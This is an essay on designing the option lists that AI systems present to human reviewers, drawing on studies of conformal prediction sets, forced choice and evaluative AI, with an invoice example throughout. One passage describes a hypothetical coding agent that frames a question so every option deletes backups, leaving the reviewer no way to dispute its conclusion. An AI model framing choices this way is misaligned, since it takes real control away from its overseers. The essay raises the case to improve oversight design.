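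On either explanation, the number of options can change what people choose even if no one examines the case more closely. Suppose that 20% of clerks reject the AI's recommendation when they are shown one alternative. On Luce's model, adding a second alternative of equal appeal raises that to 33%. The clerks would then reject more of the correct recommendations as well as more of the wrong ones, though a manager might take the lower adherence as a sign that they are using their judgement.

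Designers should also be wary of splitting one action into several options. "Hold until the supplier replies" and "Hold until month end" are nearly the same decision, but as two buttons they may get more clicks in total than a single "Hold payment" button would.

### When one option is right

For a question with a right answer, the number of options affects accuracy in two ways. The list may omit the right answer, or it may include the right answer while the reviewer picks another. Coverage is the share of cases in which the option set contains the right answer. In a forced choice, a reviewer can't be right when the answer is missing, so:

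> accuracy = coverage × accuracy when the right answer is listed

Longer lists usually raise the first number and lower the second. Here are three invented designs, each applied to 1,000 cases:

| List | Coverage | Accuracy when listed | Overall accuracy | Right answer missing | Reviewer picks wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 50 cases | about 142 cases |
| Medium | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 100 cases | 63 cases |
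| Short | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 200 cases | 8 cases |

The medium list is best here, but different numbers would favour a different length. The short list could mislead a company that studied only its reviewers, because they pick correctly 99% of the time when the list includes the correct option. Most of the short list's errors happen because that option is left out before anyone sees the prompt.

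The formula also shows how far accuracy can fall before a longer list stops helping. Moving from the short list to the medium one raises coverage from 80% to 90%, which helps as long as accuracy when the answer is listed stays above 0.79 / 0.90, or about 88%.

### Setting coverage in advance

An AI system can list its three most probable answers every time, and its developer can then measure how often the right one is among them. With a conformal predictor, the developer instead chooses the coverage first, meaning how often the list should include the right answer, and the predictor decides how many answers to list in each case. This list is called a prediction set.

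The method needs an AI model that gives each possible answer a probability, and past cases with known answers. Suppose a company has 99 settled invoices and wants 90% coverage. For each invoice, it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right action. The company sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90, which is the 90th. If that score is 0.80, the system will list every action with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80, or 0.20, for new invoices.

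The length of the list now depends on the case. For a routine invoice, the model may give "Pay in full" a probability of 0.96 and no other option more than 0.20, so the list has one entry. If the invoice contains an overcharge, the model may give 0.55 to paying in full, 0.35 to paying the undisputed part and 0.07 to holding the payment, so the list has two entries. For a confusing invoice, it may give three options probabilities of 0.36, 0.31 and 0.24, so the list has all three.

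This works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If the model is overconfident, calibrating on past cases shifts the threshold to compensate. But the new cases must be like the old ones. If the company calibrates the system in a year of stable prices and all its suppliers then raise them, the 90% guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also applies only to the average. Coverage could be 94% on 900 routine invoices and 54% on 100 invoices with a price change, where the reviewer is most needed, and still average 90%.

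This method doesn't directly apply to a language model that writes its own options, as Claude does for AskUserQuestion, because the model has no fixed set of answers with a probability for each. The developer can still measure coverage by counting how often the model's list included the right action in settled cases.

The best coverage level depends on how well people choose from lists of each length. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) describes a way to find it by trying several levels on real people and discarding the worse ones. To reduce the number of trials, the method relies on the assumption that anyone who finds the right answer in a long list would also have found it in a shorter list that still contained it. One person's answer then provides evidence about several list lengths. In the paper's study, in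 which 2,751 people labelled images, people did no worse on average with the shorter list, which supports a weaker version of the assumption.

The assumption may not hold for invoices, because a wrong option can be useful if it shows the reviewer what to check. A list with both "Pay at new price" and "Pay at old price" shows the clerk that there are two prices. If the system drops "Pay at new price" and leaves "Pay at old price" and "Hold payment", the clerk may no longer see what the question is about, and may hold the payment as a result.

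### What people did with lists that varied

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether lists that vary in length help people more than lists of a fixed length. The researchers recruited 450 people for three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, and classifying a name in a sentence. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's three most probable answers, and some saw a conformal prediction set, which varies in length. The researchers matched how often the two kinds of list contained the correct answer, and participants could choose an answer that wasn't on their list.

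People with conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people who always saw three answers, by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations, which are medium-sized effects. The conformal sets were also shorter, averaging 1.68, 2.49 and 1.82 answers. When the researchers repeated the emotion task with a less efficient method that averaged 2.77 answers, accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 59.1% for the shorter sets and 55.4% for the fixed three. They had not planned this comparison and the differences are small, so it is only suggestive. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

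In this experiment, conformal sets, which are short lists that grow when the model is unsure, raised accuracy. There is little reason to think they did so by making people deliberate, because their advantage was greatest when the set contained a single answer. People who take a model's only suggestion may be right to do so, but they aren't comparing options.

On the emotion and name tasks, the model's first answer was also right more often than the answers of the people it was helping. It scored 67.2% on emotions, eight percentage points above the people with conformal sets. A company with a model like that would have made fewer errors without the reviewers. On the photographs, even people without help did better than the model, so reviewers can reduce errors where the model is weaker.

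The classifiers in these experiments are old, and a better model changes the lists. Cresswell and colleagues compared two image models whose first answers were right 61.1% and 83.3% of the time, and the better one produced more lists with a single answer. So as a company's AI system improves, its conformal lists will often shrink to one option, and a reviewer who must choose from the list will have only one button to press. If the case is trivial, the system might as well act without asking. If it is important enough to need a person, the prompt should show at least one real alternative, even if the model gives it a low probability.

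### Two, three or four

The lower limit is two options because one option isn't a choice. The evidence for the upper limit of four is indirect. Physicians in the trial by Altinger and colleagues were no more likely to leave the existing plan with four alternatives than with two, but this result concerns uptake, and the groups were small. In the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, lists averaging fewer than three answers, out of ten or twenty possible labels, contained the right one 92% to 98% of the time. A short list can therefore contain the right answer nearly every time if the model is good. Neither study shows that a reviewer does worse with five options than with four. The working-memory limit of about four doesn't show it either, since the options stay on the screen.

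Four therefore seems a reasonable maximum, and a company can use its own records to decide whether to show fewer. Suppose it takes 200 settled cases, has its AI system draft lists of two, three and four options for each, and finds that the lists include the right option in 88%, 94% and 95% of cases. A trial then shows that when the right option is listed, reviewers pick it 95% of the time from two options and 92% of the time from three. The third option is worth including because reviewers would choose correctly in about 86% of all cases (0.94 × 0.92), compared with 84% with two options (0.88 × 0.95). A fourth option would add the right answer to the list in only 1% more cases, so it would help only if reviewers still picked the right option from the list more than about 91% of the time.

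This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but they rarely are. Suppose that stopping all payments to a supplier because of suspected fraud is the right action for one invoice in 500. Adding it as a fourth option would raise coverage by only 0.2 percentage points. But if each missed fraud costs €50,000, leaving the option out costs up to €100 per invoice on average, far more than a few extra seconds of reading would cost. An option like this can be worth listing every time, or the system can show it only when something in the file points to fraud.

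### The invoice prompt, trimmed

The invoice prompt can drop its third option, holding the payment. All 200 valves have arrived, and the manufacturer owes at least €8,000 whichever price applies. Holding the whole payment risks interest on that undisputed €8,000, and paying it keeps the remaining €1,200 open just as well. The other two options correspond to the two possible answers about the price.

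A reviewer handling an invoice that exceeds its purchase order, such as invoice 2291, might see two options. The recommended option is to pay in full, because the supplier is reliable and the amount matches its current price list. The other is to pay only the undisputed part.

A clerk who deliberates now only has to decide whether the old price or the new one applies. With a clerk who scans, the shorter list could make the expensive error more common. Suppose the label makes "Pay in full" twice as attractive to such clerks as either of the other options. On Luce's model, 50% of them choose it from the list of three and 67% from the list of two. The share who choose correctly also rises, from 25% to 33%, but two thirds of the clerks who would have chosen "Hold payment", at the cost of a little interest, now make a €1,200 error instead. Keeping a wrong option on the list for careless clerks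 to choose would reduce these losses, but it would not get anyone to look up the order date.

The shorter list also depends more on the system having the facts right. If the warehouse has just told the clerk that 30 of the valves are cracked, the €8,000 is no longer undisputed. Clicking either of the remaining buttons would then pay for damaged goods, and the clerk has no other way to answer in the window.

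## Forcing a choice or leaving a way out

The trimmed invoice prompt has two buttons, and a clerk who knows that 30 of the valves are cracked has no good reason to press either. A third button, for cases outside the list, would give the clerk a way to respond. But in a large experiment on whether to offer such a button, people gave more correct answers without it.

### The evidence for forcing

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared the two approaches in an image-labelling study in which 2,751 people made 194,407 predictions. Each question showed a picture distorted by visual noise and a prediction set drawn from 16 categories, such as clock, bear and truck. In the strict version, participants had to choose from the set. The lenient version encouraged them to do so but also let them select "Other" and pick a category outside the set.

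The classifier that supplied the sets was right on 84.8% of the pictures on its own, and people without help were right on 76.0%. The researchers compared both versions at many levels of coverage, and the strict version was more accurate across the whole competitive range.

The "Other" option helped when the set lacked the right category and the participant found it anyway, but did harm when the participant left a set that contained the right category and chose a wrong one. The harmful cases consistently outnumbered the helpful ones. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez argue that free choice works well only if people learn to judge well when to leave the set, which their participants evidently hadn't done.

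Part of the advantage arises because forcing participants to choose from the set can raise accuracy even if they look no harder at the picture. For example, if the set has one entry and that entry is right, a participant who must choose from it can't be wrong.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a series of linked decisions. In the study, 1,600 people played a game in which a fire spreads across a grid of 100 forest tiles and the player puts out one burning tile at a time. The system faded out the tiles that an AI agent rated poorly, and players couldn't select them. The best setting was narrow, keeping roughly those tiles rated within a tenth of the scale of the top tile. At that setting, players scored 29.65% higher than people playing without restrictions and 2.31% higher than the agent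 playing alone.

The result shows that a person limited to a good list can do better than both an unaided person and the machine. But no group in the game could see the agent's selection and ignore it, so the result doesn't show whether that freedom would have helped or hurt.

### When forcing wins

The outcome depends on how often an exit rescues a case and how often it spoils one. Forcing gives more correct answers when:

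> share of cases with the right answer missing × rate at which free reviewers would find it < share of cases with the right answer listed × rate at which free reviewers leave the list and fail

Suppose the list lacks the right answer in 5% of cases, and reviewers who may answer outside it would find the right answer in half of those. Letting them do so corrects 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 of all cases, or 25 in 1,000. Suppose also that when the list does contain the right answer, these reviewers leave it for a wrong one 4% of the time. That adds errors in 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038 of all cases, or 38 in 1,000, so requiring a choice from the list results in 13 fewer errors per 1,000 cases.

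Now suppose the right answer is missing from the list in 20% of cases. The exit prevents errors in 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 of cases, or 100 in 1,000, and causes errors in 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032, or 32 in 1,000, for a net gain of 68 cases per 1,000. With the same 50% and 4% rates, the two designs break even when the right answer is missing about 7.4% of the time.

The condition overstates the benefit of forcing, because it assumes that everyone who left the list and failed would have been right if confined to it. Some of them would have picked a wrong option from the list. If only 60% would have been right, forcing saves about 23 of the 38 cases in the first example, fewer than the 25 the exit saves, so leaving a way out becomes the better choice. The assumption is safest for short lists, and it holds exactly for a list of one.

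How often reviewers find a missing answer depends on what they know that the system doesn't. In the image study, people and the classifier looked at the same noisy picture, and a picture the classifier gets wrong is probably hard for many people too. Straitouri and colleagues note that people often have important information that is hard to quantify, such as what a doctor learns from talking with patients. The clerk who knows about the cracked valves has this kind of information, and can use it to see both that the list is wrong and what to do about it.

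Average accuracy can also hide errors caused by forcing a choice. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) use "counterfactual harm" for cases that people would have gotten right by themselves but get wrong when they must choose from a prediction set. On noisy pictures of the same kind, every system that restricted people's choices caused some of this harm, and the systems with the highest average accuracy exceeded a harm limit of 1% of cases.

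A company can roughly estimate this harm before it forces clerks to choose from a list. It can take past cases that clerks settled without the AI system, have the system draft a list for each, and count the cases in which the clerk was right but the list omits the clerk's answer. If this happens in 8 out of 200 cases, forcing a choice would have turned a correct decision into an error at least 4% of the time. The figure could be higher, since a clerk may also pick a wrong option when the right one is listed. These errors matter especially where a law or an auditor holds clerks responsible, because they would have to answer for payments they had no way to refuse.

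### When the system writes its own list

Every picture in the image study belonged to one of the 16 categories, so a participant who looked outside the offered set only had to search the remaining categories, but nobody has a complete list of what can be wrong with an invoice.

The researchers also knew roughly how often their sets would leave out the right answer, because they had calibrated them on 120 pictures with known answers. For a language model's options, that rate is unknown until the developer measures it. The options could include the right answer 98% of the time or 70%. With the rates used above, forcing a choice works better than leaving a way out at 98%, but much worse at 70%.

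Another problem is that the system under review decides which answers the reviewer can give. This was partly true of the image classifier, but the classifier could only score fixed categories, and a separate rule set the cut-off. A language model also writes the question. Suppose a coding agent wrongly concludes that last year's backups are duplicates and asks, "Delete the old backups now, or after tonight's migration?" Both options delete the backups, so a reviewer who can only pick one of them cannot dispute the agent's conclusion. The invoice prompt has the same fault, since both of its options are payments.

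Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez don't claim that their result covers such cases. They list language models among the settings that need further study, and they call for trials with domain experts, such as doctors, in place of paid online participants. They also point out that aircraft already have systems that automatically stop pilots from taking certain actions. But engineers design those systems to block actions they have reason to think are dangerous, whereas a forced choice blocks every action the AI system didn't list, including correct ones.

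Forcing a choice makes more sense when the options resemble the picture categories. Suppose a company has 40 cost centres and asks a clerk which one should bear the cost of an invoice. The company knows the full list and can tell from past invoices how often a short list of three contains the right one. If the figure is 98% and accountants can easily move a charge later, the company can reasonably require a choice from the three. It should check the figure again after a reorganisation.

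### What a closed list does to reviewers

Giving reviewers a way out helps only if they notice that the list is incomplete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using diagrams that sort the reasons a car might fail to start into branches, such as problems with the battery or the fuel system. They left branches out of some diagrams and found that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing. The diagrams had a catch-all branch for other problems, but people who saw a shortened diagram assigned far fewer of the failures to that branch than they should have.

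This finding only partly supports giving reviewers a way out. It suggests that a forced list of plausible options could go unchallenged for months, because reviewers won't notice what is missing. But many reviewers would also never use a way out if they had one, because a button marked "Other" does little to remind them of a missing possibility, such as cracked valves.

Naming a few likely problems in the exit option might help. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, people judged that cause to be more important. A line that mentions damaged goods and changed orders may likewise remind reviewers of problems that "Other" would not. But adding detail to the trees had only small effects, and the participants were judging the causes of a fault, not approving an action, so a company would need to test the wording on its own reviewers.

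Forcing a choice also changes which options people pick. In a 2003 article on consumer decisions, Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson reported that when people were free to choose nothing, options that were average in every respect lost disproportionately many choices. People were also less drawn to compromise options. This is probably because people who are unsure take a middle option when they have to choose, since it is easy to defend.

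The original three-option invoice prompt had a middle option of this kind, paying the undisputed part. Suppose 100 clerks answer that prompt and 60 choose the partial payment, 35 because they checked the order date and 25 because it looks safest. All 60 are right, and their manager sees 60 good decisions. If the next invoice is fraudulent, the 25 who guessed may send most of the money to a thief. An exit would have let them say they were unsure, and the company could have learned how many clerks were guessing.

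Dhar and Simonson studied preferences, which have no right answer, so their results show how choices shift, not whether accuracy improves. An option not to choose can also attract people who could have decided correctly with a little more effort.

### What each exit costs

Companies have little experimental evidence about which kind of exit to offer, so they have to consider what each would cost and how a clerk in a hurry might misuse it.

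| Exit | What it costs | How a reviewer might misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | Someone else has to work out the right action | Clearing a hard case from the queue without explaining the problem |
| Ask for more information | Delay, and the time of whoever answers | Asking for facts that are already in the file |
| Decide later | Missed deadlines, and a second reading of the case | Leaving hard cases for a colleague |
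| Free text | Typing, and the risk that the system misreads the answer | Writing "ok" or "whatever you think best" |
| Keep things as they are | Whatever the present situation costs | Choosing it because doing nothing feels safe |

The usefulness of a request for more information depends on who or what answers it. If the clerk's request goes back to the AI system under review, a system that misread the order date may well repeat the mistake. A link to the purchase order would settle the date better than another summary. A question about the condition of the valves should go to the warehouse.

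Deferring is safe only if the agent waits. If the tool lets questions expire, a clerk who presses "Decide later" may be approving whatever the agent does when the time runs out. The button should stop the countdown, and the prompt should show the date by which the company needs a decision.

Keeping things as they are can be the best way out or the worst. If a coding agent proposes to delete files, leaving them in place for another day usually does almost no harm. If an invoice is due, leaving it alone means paying late. People may also keep things as they are just because the alternatives are hard to compare, as Redelmeier and Shafir believed some of the physicians they studied did.

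Free text lets reviewers give an answer that no list would have contained. The clerk could write, "Deduct the 30 cracked valves and pay for the rest at the old price." The right amount is 170 × €40 = €6,800, but a system that applied the new price would calculate 170 × €46 = €7,820, so the system should show the clerk the amount before it pays. This adds a second prompt, but the clerk knows what amount to expect and can check it.

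The effort an exit takes also affects how people use it. If a listed option takes one click and the exit requires a long explanation and a manager's approval, the clerk is effectively forced to pick from the list. If the exit takes one click and removes the case from the clerk's queue, it becomes the quickest way to finish the day's work. A fair compromise is to require one click and a short note about the problem, and to keep the case under the clerk's name until someone settles it.

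A company can compare how often clerks use the exit with how often its lists omit the right action. Suppose tests on settled cases show that the lists omit it 6% of the time. If clerks use the exit in only 0.5% of live cases, they are probably choosing a wrong action in many cases where the right one is missing. If they use it in 20%, the lists may have become worse, or clerks may be avoiding difficult decisions.

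It may also help to tell reviewers how often the list leaves out the right answer. Cresswell and colleagues showed participants the coverage rate alongside each prediction set, and participants benefited from the sets while remaining free to choose answers outside them. But the experiment did not test the effect of the coverage rate alone, and a reviewer who reads "right 94% of the time" might feel free to stop checking.

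### The invoice prompt with an exit

The exit on the invoice prompt has to serve a clerk who knows something that the system doesn't. "Decide later" would leave the clerk with the same two unsuitable options tomorrow. The clerk needs to report the problem and pass it to someone who can settle it, such as the buyer who placed the order:

> **Over order**
> Invoice 2291 exceeds the purchase order. How should we proceed?
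>
> 1. **Pay in full (Recommended)**: The supplier is reliable, and the amount matches its current price list.
> 2. **Pay undisputed part**: Pays the part that is not in dispute.
> 3. **Something else is wrong**: The goods may be damaged or the order may have changed, for example. Describe the problem in one line. We hold payment while the buyer checks.

This differs from the "Hold payment" option in the first version of the prompt, which stopped the payment without recording a reason or sending the case to anyone. The delay costs little compared with the error it could prevent. At 8% annual interest, a late payment of €8,000 costs about €1.75 a day, and the buyer has four days to answer before any interest is due. Paying for 30 cracked valves would cost €1,200 even at the old price.

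The company's own software should add the third line to every prompt of this kind. If the AI system decided when to include it, the line could be missing from the prompts where the system had overlooked something.

The exit doesn't help a clerk who has heard nothing from the warehouse and doesn't open the file. That clerk still sees an argument for paying in full and none for paying the undisputed part.

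## Deciding whether every option gets a reason

The obvious way to fix the invoice prompt is to add an argument for the partial payment too. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) goes further and argues that, for many important decisions, an AI system should stop recommending an answer and instead show people the evidence for and against each answer they are considering. He calls this evaluative AI.

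### The case against recommending

Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and tells you what speaks for and against it, but never gives an answer. In a survey during one of Miller's talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This doesn't show that Prudence's friends make better decisions, and preferences can be a poor guide to which approach works better. Miller cites an experiment in which participants least liked the designs that best protected them from bad advice.

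Most AI decision support resembles Bluster. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this pattern "recommend and defend". It gives little help to a reviewer who disagrees. If the system explains why it recommended full payment over partial payment, the clerk gets more arguments for full payment. A clerk who doubts them has to make the case for partial payment without help, and probably won't when busy.

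Miller bases his alternative on abductive reasoning, in which people look for the best explanation of something puzzling. They think of a few possible explanations, search for evidence for and against each, and settle on one until new evidence turns up. When a machine recommends an answer, they also have to work out why it chose that answer. The clerk then spends time judging the system's reasoning instead of the invoice.

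He also cites a 2003 study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. The best trainees quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. This supports showing people contrary evidence. It supports withholding a recommendation less strongly, because the best trainees began with a definite answer, although it was their own.

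Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three likely diagnoses out of seven possible ones, without choosing among them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees the evidence for and against it. The lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor decides which diagnoses to examine and when to stop. A list that gives a reason for every option is less flexible because it shows all the reasons at once.

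He admits that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence probably takes more effort than reading a recommendation. He therefore proposes the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale. A clerk who receives five doubtful invoices a day falls between these two cases.

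### Explaining the runner-up

An earlier experiment tried a milder change, keeping the recommendation but also explaining the AI's second choice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave 1,626 people one of three tasks: judging whether a beer review was positive or negative, doing the same for a book review, or answering multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, 84% for the reviews and 65% for the law questions. This gave each a chance to correct the other's mistakes.

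Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Some saw only that, some also saw an explanation of that answer, and others also saw explanations of the AI's top two answers. For the reviews, an explanation was a set of highlighted words in the text. For the law questions, it was an argument of up to two sentences, written by a person.

People were not significantly more accurate on any of the tasks when they saw explanations of two answers instead of one. Neither approach did significantly better than showing just the AI's answer and confidence. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time without help, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer.

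The averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and law questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. In a pilot with 50 people per group, the harm was smaller when people saw explanations of both answers. Bansal and colleagues suspected that without the second explanation, people might read a favourable opening sentence and stop before an unfavourable ending.

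They then tried explaining the second answer only when the AI's confidence was below a threshold. The threshold split each set of 50 reviews into 25 with high confidence, which contained one AI error, and 25 with low confidence, which contained seven. People became less willing to agree with the AI on the low-confidence reviews, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The AI was right about 18 of those 25 reviews, so suspicion was wrong more often than it was right.

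An AI system could use the same rule to decide when to give a reason for every option. The rule would save reading time on easy cases but fail when the system is confident but wrong. If the system were confident that the new price applies to invoice 2291, the clerk would get the one-sided version of the prompt.

### House prices with the recommendation hidden

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested Miller's proposal more directly. The researchers asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses belonged in a low, medium or high price range. Participants saw six features of each house, such as its age, location and quality of construction. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI model was wrong on six of the 12, and did not tell participants how often it was wrong.

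The model rated each feature by its weight of evidence, a measure of how far a fact favours one answer over the others:

> weight of evidence = log (how often the fact occurs when the answer is right ÷ how often it occurs when the answer is wrong)

A positive weight supports the answer, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means the fact has no bearing. Suppose that in the company's past price disputes, the order came before the increase in 90% of cases where the old price applied and in 5% of cases where the new price applied. The natural logarithm of 0.90 / 0.05 is about 2.9, so an early order date strongly supports the old price. Suppose also that the supplier was reliable in 80% of the disputes in each group. The ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so "The supplier is reliable", the first reason on the invoice prompt, would be no evidence about which price applies.

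Le and colleagues assigned participants at random to three kinds of help:

| What people saw | Brier score (lower is better) | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's prediction and the evidence about it | 0.290 | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence without the prediction | 0.295 | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence about all three prices, without a prediction | 0.267 | 53.3% | 24.4% |

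When the prediction was hidden, overreliance means people picked the same wrong price as the model, and underreliance means they picked a different price when the model was right. All three groups took about 18 minutes.

The Brier score measures how close people's stated confidence comes to the truth. Each answer's score is the squared difference between the probability the person gave it and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A clerk who is 80% sure that the old price applies scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A person's overall score is the average over many answers. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.25.

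People who saw evidence about every price had significantly better Brier scores than either of the other groups, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. But a Brier score can improve without anyone choosing differently, if people become less confident in their wrong answers. That would be useful to a company that asked its clerks how sure they were, but a clerk who clicks "Pay in full" sends the same €9,200 whether certain or hesitant.

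The figures for overreliance and underreliance do measure people's choices, and they help to separate the effects of two changes that Miller's proposal combines. Hiding the prediction while showing the same evidence cut overreliance by about 20 percentage points but raised underreliance by 23. Adding evidence about the other two prices then cut underreliance by 17 points and left overreliance almost unchanged. In this experiment, people followed fewer wrong predictions because they couldn't see them, while the evidence about every option mainly helped them find the right answer themselves.

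Le and colleagues had no group that saw the word "Recommended" together with a reason on each line, so a designer who wants to keep the word and add reasons has no direct result from their study to rely on.

### How often the AI has to be wrong

The AI's unusually high error rate also affects which kind of help looks better. People who saw evidence about every price followed wrong predictions 20.6 percentage points less often than people who saw a prediction, and rejected right ones 6.6 points more often. When half the predictions are wrong, this prevents more mistakes than it causes. If the AI were right on 900 of 1,000 cases, then at the same rates people would follow about 21 fewer wrong predictions but reject about 59 more right ones.

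The two effects balance when:

> share of cases where the AI is wrong × 20.6 = share of cases where the AI is right × 6.6

This happens when the AI is right about 76% of the time. Above that, the recommendation leads to more correct answers. Even the 76% figure favours the evidence, because it assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong price then chose the right one from the two that were left. People's rates would probably also change as they got to know a more accurate system.

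Replacing the recommendation with evidence can be worthwhile when following a wrong recommendation costs much more than rejecting a right one. Suppose an AI system is right on 98% of invoices, following a wrong recommendation costs €1,200, and rejecting a right one costs €50 in delay and staff time. With the house-price rates, the replacement would produce more errors in total, but it would save up to 0.02 × 0.206 × €1,200 = €4.94 per invoice and cost 0.98 × 0.066 × €50 = €3.23. The rates come from members of the public judging houses, so they aren't suitable for a company's budget, but the calculation shows why Miller limits his proposal to decisions with more at stake.

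### When the evidence points the wrong way

Le and colleagues also asked 95 other people to explain their choices. Those who saw evidence about all three prices were more likely than the others to mention using it. Several noticed that two prices had similar support and relied on what they knew about houses, which is the kind of comparison a list of reasons is supposed to encourage.

For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. All the participants chose medium, but the correct answer was high. The model in effect predicts the price with the greatest total weight of evidence, so anyone who compares the evidence for and against each price can work out what it would have recommended. Hiding the recommendation adds some effort but does not give people an independent source of information. If an AI system misreads the order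 date on an invoice, the same mistake will appear in its reasons for both payments.

### Income estimates with evidence on request

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such improvement. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany each made four estimates of the probability that a person earned more than the median income. They saw 20 facts about the person, including age, education and whether the job was part-time, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The AI model would have been right about 15 of the 20 people in the sample.

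| Help | Participants | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 51.7 |

The group that could request evidence had the version closest to Miller's proposal, with one button for the points in favour and another for the points against. Its average Brier score was the worst of the five groups, not far from the 0.25 that someone would score by always answering 50%, but the differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.154). The experiment could have missed a small benefit, because four estimates are too few to measure one person's skill well and Kornowicz had chosen the experiment's size to detect medium-sized effects.

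It could also have missed some harm. The gap between a recommendation alone and evidence on request, 0.057, is about three times its standard error. This is less convincing than it would be if it were the only comparison, because it is the largest of ten possible ones and Kornowicz had predicted that evidence on request would do best. The result doesn't support Miller's design and gives some reason to worry about it.

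Estimates took 10 to 16 seconds longer with evidence than with a recommendation alone or no help, so many people evidently looked at it. Of the 91 who had to ask for the evidence, 57 (63%) opened both sides in every round, and the other 34 answered at least once without seeing all of it. No group reported significantly more mental effort, perhaps because the whole task was so short.

Kornowicz also asked people how they had reached their estimates. Those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the person, while the averages in the groups with AI were between 1.6 and 2.0. He suggests that people may have left some of the thinking to the system. They may also have spent part of their answer on the AI and so said less about the facts. People who saw arguments on both sides did not report considering more facts than people who saw only a recommendation.

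### Why the two experiments disagree

The difference in AI accuracy may explain much of the disagreement. Kornowicz's model was right on 75% of cases. The rates from the house-price experiment predict no difference between giving a recommendation and giving evidence about every option when the AI is right 76% of the time. If so, the two results are compatible, although the house-price calculation concerns choices and Kornowicz's experiment measured probabilities.

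The number of possible answers also matters. When there are only two, any fact that favours one counts against the other, so the arguments about one answer cover both. With three possible house prices, evidence against "high" doesn't settle whether the price is "low" or "medium", and separate evidence about each can help people choose. An invoice prompt with two ways to pay is closer to the income task. Adding another action with its own grounds, such as rejecting a duplicate invoice, would make it more like the house-price task.

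Kornowicz points to other differences between his study and that of Le and colleagues. His participants had 20 facts to consider, while theirs had six. His participants saw the evidence in words as well as in bar charts, because people in a pretest had not understood the charts well. Those who got evidence on request had to click to see it, while Le and colleagues displayed it from the start. In Kornowicz's experiment, the group with evidence already on the screen did better than the group that had to click for it, though the difference could be due to chance. Designers who think a reason is worth writing should probably display it without requiring a click.

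Both experiments recruited members of the public, although Miller had expert work in mind. In *Visual Evaluative AI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that shows the evidence for and against whichever of seven skin diagnoses a user selects. They measured how accurately the tool's models classified images, but left testing whether it helps doctors to later work.

### Radiologists and lists of five

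Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested professionals with a list that looks much like an option set. They asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and one or two scans. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses, so they could give an answer that the AI had not suggested.

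A control group of 24 radiologists worked without help. The others saw output from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses from most to least likely with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | Radiologists | AI's first answer wrong | Average length | Gain over no help, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
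|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 24 | 5 of 20 cases | 63 words | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five diagnoses | 30 | 7 of 20 cases | 209 words | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 4 of 20 cases | 189 words | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Only the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than the control group. Those who saw five diagnoses followed the AI's mistakes much more often. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave it as their own answer in 63% of assessments if the explanation was correct, and in 80% if the explanation was wrong too. For radiologists who saw a single diagnosis, the figures were 25% and 31%. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time.

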